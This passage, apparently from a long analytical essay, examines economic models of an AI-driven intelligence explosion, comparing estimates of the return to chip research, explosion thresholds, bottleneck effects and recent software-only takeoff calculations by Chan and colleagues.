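The 1.8 is a test value. GATE's return of 1.8 is per doubling of dollars spent, but this condition uses the return per doubling of research labour, so GATE's figure can't be used here directly.

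The threshold for all sectors changes less than the return to chip research does. Cutting that return by almost two-thirds, from 5 to 1.8, doesn't quite double the threshold, because the other three sectors still contribute 2.53 to the sum. Even if chip research had no return, the threshold would be 39%.

In the scenario with 80% of software research automated, the condition fails when r_H is below about 2.5. Automating the last fifth of software research adds 0.2 to the sum, as much as automating another four percentage points of chip research at a return of 5. When AI does all software research, the condition holds at every hardware return in the table, because software alone contributes 1 and any positive contribution from other research pushes the sum above 1.

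That result depends on a software return of 1. With all of software research automated and a hardware return of 5, the software return has to be above 0.67 for an explosion. With a hardware return of 1.8, it has to be above 0.83, slightly more than Stockfish's 0.825. The October 2026 estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the return to research on software efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central value is well above both requirements, but at the bottom of the interval, the hardware return would have to be more than 9. In this scenario, better evidence on software would therefore be more useful than better evidence on chips for determining whether the explosion condition holds. Evidence on chips matters more when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, because replacing the software return of 1 with 0.825 or 1.3 then moves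 the threshold by less than one percentage point.

Bloom and colleagues tested several ways of counting chip research, which help in judging how plausible the other hardware returns are. Their narrowest industry-wide measure weights each company's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and it grows by 4.8% a year instead of the baseline 6.8%. Dividing their 35% growth in transistor density by 4.8% gives a return of 7.3. A broader measure, which grows by 7.6%, gives 4.6. The corresponding thresholds for all sectors are 10% and 14%. Counting only Intel gives a return of 2.6 and a threshold of 20%, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth of its research is a poor guide to how much research the industry needed.

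A more serious doubt is whether the 5 fits the slides' equations, in which labour is the only input to chip research, because the 5 also covers laboratories and equipment. Forethought's correction for this, a factor of 0.6, reduces the 5 to 3 and would raise the threshold for all sectors from 13% to 18%. That correction may be too large for a fast-growing economy, because companies can also invest in more laboratories. A model that included laboratory equipment would have an extra loop from output to chip research, which would lower the threshold again.

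### How long an explosion would take

The condition determines whether growth explodes but not when, so Davidson and colleagues simulated the timing. Output becomes infinite after about 16 years if AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, and after about nine years if it does 20%. These figures come from the note to their chart. The main text reverses the two times, but the note must be right because more automation strengthens every loop. In a third simulation, AI does all of software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite after about six years.

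The third simulation is the fastest even though its sum, 1.33, is lower than the 1.51 for 20% automation everywhere. This is probably because software starts out improving much faster than chips. The column cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Hardware in the simulations starts out improving 37% a year, a figure from Epoch AI. When AI does all of software research, three-quarters of the feedback goes through software, whereas equal automation everywhere sends two-thirds of it through hardware.

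Starting growth rates don't appear in the explosion condition, which depends only on whether each round of feedback is larger than the last. They depend on the constant θ in the law of motion, and θ cancels out of that comparison. But starting growth rates do affect when the singularities occur. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, the singularities would come twice as late, after 32, 18 and 12 years.

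The third simulation shows how much the starting growth of chips matters. When AI does all the software research and the software return is 1, the law of motion for software reduces to

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × computation^λ

Only more computation can then speed up software progress. With λ = 1, constant spending on chips, and no help from AI in designing them, software's growth rate after six years is 6.6 times its initial level if chips improve by 37% a year, but only 1.8 times if they improve by 10% a year.

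Over six years, therefore, the growth rate that chips start with matters more than the hardware return. Lowering r_H from 5 to 1.8 while keeping the 37% start halves the margin by which the sum exceeds 1, from 0.33 to 0.17. In the two simulations with equal automation, the margins differ by a factor of four, but the times to singularity differ by less than a factor of two. On that very rough guide, the lower return would delay the six-year singularity by a year or two. In the simulation with 15% automation everywhere, it would lower the sum from 1.13 to 0.65 and prevent a singularity.

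The 37% may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* now finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It averages over all the chips bought in each quarter, and most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose high margins mean its chips offer less performance per dollar than some rivals. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. In the chip-only loop described earlier, with a return of 5 and λ = 1, raising the starting growth from 37% to 49% would shorten the time to the runaway from 4.0 years to 3.1.

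A lower starting rate is also defensible, and Appendix C of the paper uses slower rates. Chips have improved quickly partly because the industry kept hiring a larger share of the world's engineers, which can't continue forever. In the model's long run, without AI, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. At 1% population growth and a return of 5, H would grow by 5% a year. A simulation based on recent trends therefore starts in a period of unusually fast growth, although AI might well take over research before that period ends.

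### The 7.4% growth in researchers

To support their calibration, Davidson and colleagues say that the number of chip researchers has grown by 7.4% a year and that this matches Bloom and colleagues. The figure is close, but it does not appear in the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' study. Their baseline there is 6.8%, and the alternatives are 4.8%, 5.6%, 7.6% and, for Intel alone or together with its rival AMD, 13.6%.

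The number is exactly 37% divided by 5, so it appears to be the research growth needed for chips to improve by 37% a year at a return of 5, rather than a separate measurement. If so, the comparison is a reasonable check, and the calibration passes it. Part of the gap may come from compounding. Growth of 37% a year equals 31.5% with continuous compounding, the convention behind Bloom and colleagues' 35%. Dividing 31.5% by 5 gives 6.3%, which is slightly below their baseline rather than slightly above it.

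By the same check, the historical record fits a return of 5 or 7 much better than one of 1.8. With r_H at 1.8, chips could improve by 37% a year only if research grew by about 20% a year, far faster than it grew by any of the industry-wide measures. With r_H at 7, research would have to grow by 5.3% a year, which is within the range of those measures. A value as low as 1.8 makes more sense as a guess about the future, when chips are closer to their physical limits, or as an allowance for laboratories that don't grow along with AI labour.

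Even a good match with past data tests the return to research only under fairly steady growth, which an explosion would by definition depart from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a September paper that cites the network model, lists several open problems, including measuring research returns away from steady growth, modelling software, hardware and data as separate research sectors, and estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback included. The network model supplies an equation for much of this, but its parameter values still come from decades in which people did the research.

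### Bottlenecks and the pace of automation

Davidson and colleagues describe their result as "a statement about possibility". They concede that 13% may seem surprisingly low and rests on simplifying assumptions. Near the threshold, output could take many decades to explode. The six-year figure comes from a rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks, and physical constraints on building computers could slow the process.

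The slides' equations also have no hardware ceiling. If chips reached a ceiling with automation at 15% everywhere, the sum would drop from 1.13 to 0.38 and growth would stop accelerating, though the economy might have grown enormously by then.

The model's most important simplification is its Cobb-Douglas form, which puts no limit on the gains from adding AI labour. The bottleneck formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review instead makes tasks depend on each other. With ρ at −0.5 and AI doing a fifth of the tasks, no amount of AI labour can more than roughly double what the human workforce achieves alone.

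The column attributes this objection to a 2026 working paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti and calls the effect "endogenous dampening". The explosion condition depends on how much effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. This increase always equals the automation share under Cobb-Douglas, but with bottlenecks it starts at that share and falls as AI labour becomes abundant.

With ρ again at −0.5, the gain from each extra 1% of AI labour shrinks quickly as AI labour grows. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector and at first puts as much labour into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs. An extra 1% of AI labour then adds 0.2% to effective labour, which is above the 0.13% needed for an explosion. After AI labour has grown 100-fold, an extra 1% adds only 0.024%. The sum in the condition has fallen from 1.51 to 0.18, and growth is no longer accelerating.

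Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI would not stay at 20%. If it keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, the shrinking number of human tasks can offset the dampening. They conclude in the abstract that bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

The same example gives an idea of what counts as fast. To keep the feedback just at the threshold, AI would have to do 46% of tasks by the time AI labour had grown 100-fold, and 80% by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. After that, each further tenfold increase in AI labour has to cut the remaining human share by a little more than half. Because AI labour itself would be growing faster and faster, automation would have to speed up too. (The example leaves out the direct boost to output when AI takes over a task, which would make the requirement somewhat easier.)

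How quickly AI learns the remaining tasks therefore matters more than how many it can already do. Humans may always do some tasks, because the work needs a physical presence, the law requires a person, or customers want one. If AI never took over a tenth of the tasks in every sector, the feedback in this example could still stay above the threshold until AI labour had grown about 120,000-fold, provided AI took over the other nine-tenths in time. With a hardware return of 1.8, the limit would be about 32,000-fold. Either amount of growth would transform the economy but stop short of a singularity.

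Chip design gives some reason to take the objection seriously. For decades, software has laid out circuits that engineers once drew by hand, and chip progress did not accelerate as a result. Those programs may never have done as much as 20% of the research, measured by what the tasks would have cost. But if they did, the Cobb-Douglas version of the model would have predicted an explosion in chips alone. Engineers instead moved on to the tasks that the software could not do, and the industry kept hiring, roughly as a version with bottlenecks would have predicted.

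## Which sources the estimates share, and recent models that use none

The Full Takeoff Model, GATE, Forethought's note and the innovation-network model all start from a hardware return of 5 or 5.2. All four figures depend on the research spending data that Bloom and colleagues collected for their study of chips, so the agreement among them is much weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be.

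| Model | Year | Output | Research input | Source of the return | Starting value | Value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 2017 | transistor density | spending divided by skilled wages | own data | 5 | 5 |
| Full Takeoff Model (*Takeoff speeds report*) | 2023 | FLOP per dollar | cumulative dollars, after inflation | spending data from Bloom and colleagues, chip prices from Epoch AI | 5.2 | 5.2, falling near physical limits |
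| *GATE*, paper | 2025 | FLOP per year per dollar | dollars per year | Full Takeoff Model | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| GATE, documentation | 2025 | FLOP per year per dollar | dollars per year | Full Takeoff Model | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Forethought | 2025 | FLOP per dollar | cognitive labour | Full Takeoff Model | about 5 | about 4, for the whole loop |
| Network model (Davidson and colleagues) | 2026 | FLOP per dollar | research labour | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | 5 |

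The adjusted values are not comparable with each other, because they count different inputs and Forethought's also includes the gain from training more capable models.

### One record of research spending

GATE and Forethought both cite Davidson's 2023 report, which has no independent measure of chip research. According to the notes in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson took one of Bloom and colleagues' spending series and extended it past 2015 using recent growth in research spending. He adjusted it for general inflation, whereas Bloom and colleagues had divided by skilled wages. The network model's value of 5 comes directly from Bloom and colleagues.

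A mistake in the spending data would therefore move every estimate in the same direction, so close agreement between the estimates doesn't rule one out. Suppose research grew one percentage point a year faster than the data show, because they miss many new companies and public laboratories. The return from Bloom and colleagues would fall from 5.1 (before rounding) to 4.5, and Davidson's would fall from 5.2 to 4.4.

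The measures of chip progress are more varied. For the long run, Davidson read values of FLOP per dollar for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an appendix to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on how much computation advanced AI might need. For 2006 to 2022, he used Epoch AI's data on graphics chips (GPUs). All growth rates in the next table use continuous compounding.

| Period | Measure of progress | Growth of progress | Growth of research | Return |
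|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2014 | transistor density | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| 1970–2018 | FLOP per dollar | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | FLOP per dollar | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | FLOP per dollar | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 | FLOP per dollar, GPUs | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The two values near 5 come from different periods. One uses four decades of transistor density, and the other uses 16 years of GPU prices, when both research and prices were changing more slowly. Their agreement therefore looks partly like luck. Over roughly the same half-century, the returns are 5.1 for transistor density and 6.7 for FLOP per dollar, because the price of computation fell much faster than density rose.

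The last two rows use the same growth rate for research, so the entire difference between 4.3 and 5.2 comes from the choice of chips. The GPU figure has some outside support. Epoch AI's study of GPU prices cites an estimate by Su and colleagues that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017, or 29% a year. But this estimate is for speed, not price, and a faster chip may also cost more.

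Measuring research by yearly rather than cumulative spending would change the result again. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that real research spending grew about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. Cumulative spending grew 5.4% a year, because it still reflected the faster growth of earlier decades. Dividing 28% by 4% gives a return of 7. This matters for GATE, whose equation uses yearly spending but whose return was estimated from cumulative spending. The two measures would be interchangeable if research spending had grown at a constant rate, but its growth had been slowing since the 1970s.

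The models share contributors as well as data. Davidson wrote the 2023 report and co-wrote both Forethought's note and the network model. Epoch AI programmed the Full Takeoff Model, supplied the GPU data behind the estimate of 5.2 and then built GATE. Anton Korinek, who also co-wrote the network model, commented on the 2023 report. A different group might have defined the chip industry more broadly or counted its research differently, though this overlap doesn't make the estimates wrong.

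The estimates near 5 therefore rest on about one measurement of how fast research grew and two fairly separate measurements of how fast chips improved. The chip measurements overlap somewhat, since denser chips are one reason computation became cheaper. A new measurement of chip research, built from company accounts or employment records without the data from Bloom and colleagues, would add more evidence than another model that cites either source.

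### Are chips still improving at the assumed rate?

GATE assumes that hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year, and the network model assumes 37%. Nearly half of this gap arises because GATE's figure is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to about 32% with annual compounding.

| | Annual growth | Continuous growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 32% | 27.5% | 2.5 years |
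| Network model | 37% | 31.5% | 2.2 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 40% | 1.7 years |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year. The network model's rate is just inside that interval, and GATE's is just below it. The data cover 24 kinds of AI chip. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. It uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach.

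A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did at launch in 2016, an increase of 49% a year over nine years. This compares only two chips, both from one company, but it suggests that the fast growth since 2023 isn't just a rebound from a few bad years.

Progress was very uneven within those three years. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the following year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips rose from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to almost four-fifths a year later. The measured rate depends heavily on when a new generation comes out and how quickly Nvidia can make it.

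Hardware efficiency growth of 40% a year would give a return of 7.4 if research were still growing by 5.4% a year, the rate in Davidson's most recent data. Current chip prices therefore imply a return above 5.2 unless research growth has risen by almost half, to 7.7% a year.

Some companies' research has grown faster than that. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives growth from 2016 to 2021 of 19% a year at Nvidia, 17% at ASML and 4% to 5% at TSMC. *GATE* lists their 2022 research budgets as $5.3 billion, $3.4 billion and $5.5 billion. Weighted by those budgets, research at the three companies grew by about 13% a year, which would give a return of only 3. But Intel's budget was $17.5 billion, more than the other three combined. If Intel's research had not grown at all, the average for the four would be about 6%, and the return about 7. These growth rates also predate the recent rise in demand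 for AI chips, which has probably made Nvidia's research spending grow even faster.

When research spending rises suddenly, the ratio also depends on whether one counts yearly or cumulative spending. Suppose the industry's research spending had grown by 5% a year for decades and then grew by 15% a year for three years. Cumulative spending would grow by only 5.8% a year in those three years. If chips improved by 40% a year, the return would be 2.7 on yearly spending and 6.9 on cumulative spending. The lower figure would be misleading, because chips sold during the surge would mostly result from earlier research.

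Taken together, recent figures probably raise the estimated return if we count the whole industry's cumulative research, and lower it if we count only the yearly budgets of the fastest-growing AI chip companies. Three years of price data are too few to show which is right. With research growth fixed at 5.4%, the return is 1.1 in the slow first half of the period and about 13 in the fast second half. The prices also cover only AI chips, while the research data cover the whole semiconductor industry. If companies moved engineers from phone chips to AI chips, AI chips would improve faster without any increase in total research, and the ratio would overstate the return.

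Profit margins add another source of error. Epoch AI values most chips at the price customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. A shift in purchases from Nvidia's chips to Google's would look like technical progress even if neither company had improved its designs.

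### Holding the supply of chips constant

The latest work on AI research and takeoff often avoids these problems by leaving out chip research. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues assume that the stock of compute stays roughly constant. They focus on software because making hardware involves long delays and because AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research.

Existing chips might also be enough to start the process. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing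 power to run than today's systems do.

They then calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all of the research. The estimates they use average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across three areas of AI research, which gives a software return of about 1.4. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and software has improved roughly 400-fold.

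Better chips would add much less in that time. If hardware efficiency grew by 49% a year, it would rise by about 76% over the 17 months, which is less than one doubling, while software would double more than eight times. Past price declines show a similar imbalance. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Hardware improving at 49% a year would account for about 18% of the slowest decline and 6% of the fastest, measured on a logarithmic scale.

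Even so, holding compute constant has a noticeable effect on the timing. A rough extension of their equation lets the number of AI researchers rise with both software quality and the stock of compute:

growth rate of software = constant × (compute × software)^1.40 × software^(−1.01)

With constant compute, this reproduces their 17 months. If compute grows by 49% a year, the tenfold speed-up comes after about 12 months. The effect is this large because, with λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. A λ that high is hard to believe for very large workforces, so 12 months is probably too short.

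The actual supply of compute has been growing much faster than 49% a year, mainly because companies are buying more chips. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. The computing power sold each quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, or nearly fourfold a year. Performance per dollar accounts for only a quarter of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If the stock of compute kept growing fourfold a year, the equation above would give a tenfold speed-up in about seven months. This extra speed doesn't depend on r_H, because it comes from larger purchases and existing chip designs.

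### When the omission starts to matter

The hardware return matters only after AI systems have done a lot of chip research and factories have made the resulting chips. Given the delays Forethought describes, that could easily take longer than the 17 months in the software calculation. It is therefore reasonable to leave r_H out of a forecast of the first year or two after AI takes over AI research.

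Omitting the return to hardware research would still matter little for some time even after AI-designed chips began to arrive. Suppose AI raises chip research tenfold and keeps it there, with λ = 0.4 and chips already improving by 49% a year. The rate of improvement immediately rises 2.5-fold whatever the return to hardware research, which affects only how quickly progress then slows down.

| Years after the increase | Rise in H with r_H = 1.8 | Rise in H with r_H = 5.2 |
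|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| 5 | 29-fold | 69-fold |

This calculation leaves out physical limits and manufacturing delays. If the delays add two or three years, the difference between returns of 1.8 and 5.2 would have a large effect only about five to eight years after AI took over chip research. A precise value for returns isn't necessary for forecasts that end earlier, although a good estimate of λ may be.

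The omission could matter more if software progress faded. The three software estimates that Chan and colleagues use have 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, the threshold for software research to accelerate on its own. Under Forethought's rule of adding the two returns, a software return of 0.73 would need a hardware return of 0.27 to reach the threshold, and a software return of 0.38 would need 0.62. Every published hardware return is above 0.62. A software-only model could then correctly predict that an initial burst of progress would fade, but miss a slower acceleration once better chips arrived.

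Chan and colleagues recognise that hardware could make an intelligence explosion more likely, because AI already helps to design chips and could speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. They also share Davidson's concern that growing supplies of compute may have inflated the software estimates, and add that some improvements in algorithms help only in very large training runs. If a model uses those estimates but holds compute constant, its results may still depend on the hardware progress it leaves out.

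The other way chips could set the pace is by limiting experiments. The evidence Chan and colleagues review suggests that software progress alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, since they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Researchers would need more compute to keep software progress accelerating, so the chip industry's return would matter from the start. But some very small experiments already predict what happens at larger scales, and AI researchers might find better ways to make such predictions. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want more data.

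*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* excludes growth in compute from its definition of acceleration. As quoted by Chan and colleagues, the definition requires AI to speed up its own progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour and training compute. This separates AI's contribution from the effect of buying more chips, which helps in interpreting the next few years, when either could cause rapid AI progress. Over a longer period, the definition is restrictive. If AI designed much better chips and companies used them for larger training runs, AI's own work might accelerate progress, yet the extra compute would count as an outside input.

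Chan and colleagues show the same emphasis in their policy proposals. They want governments to consider requiring leading AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. These reports would greatly improve estimates of the software return. The rules would not cover most chip designers and manufacturers, so the research side of the hardware return would remain about as uncertain as it is now.
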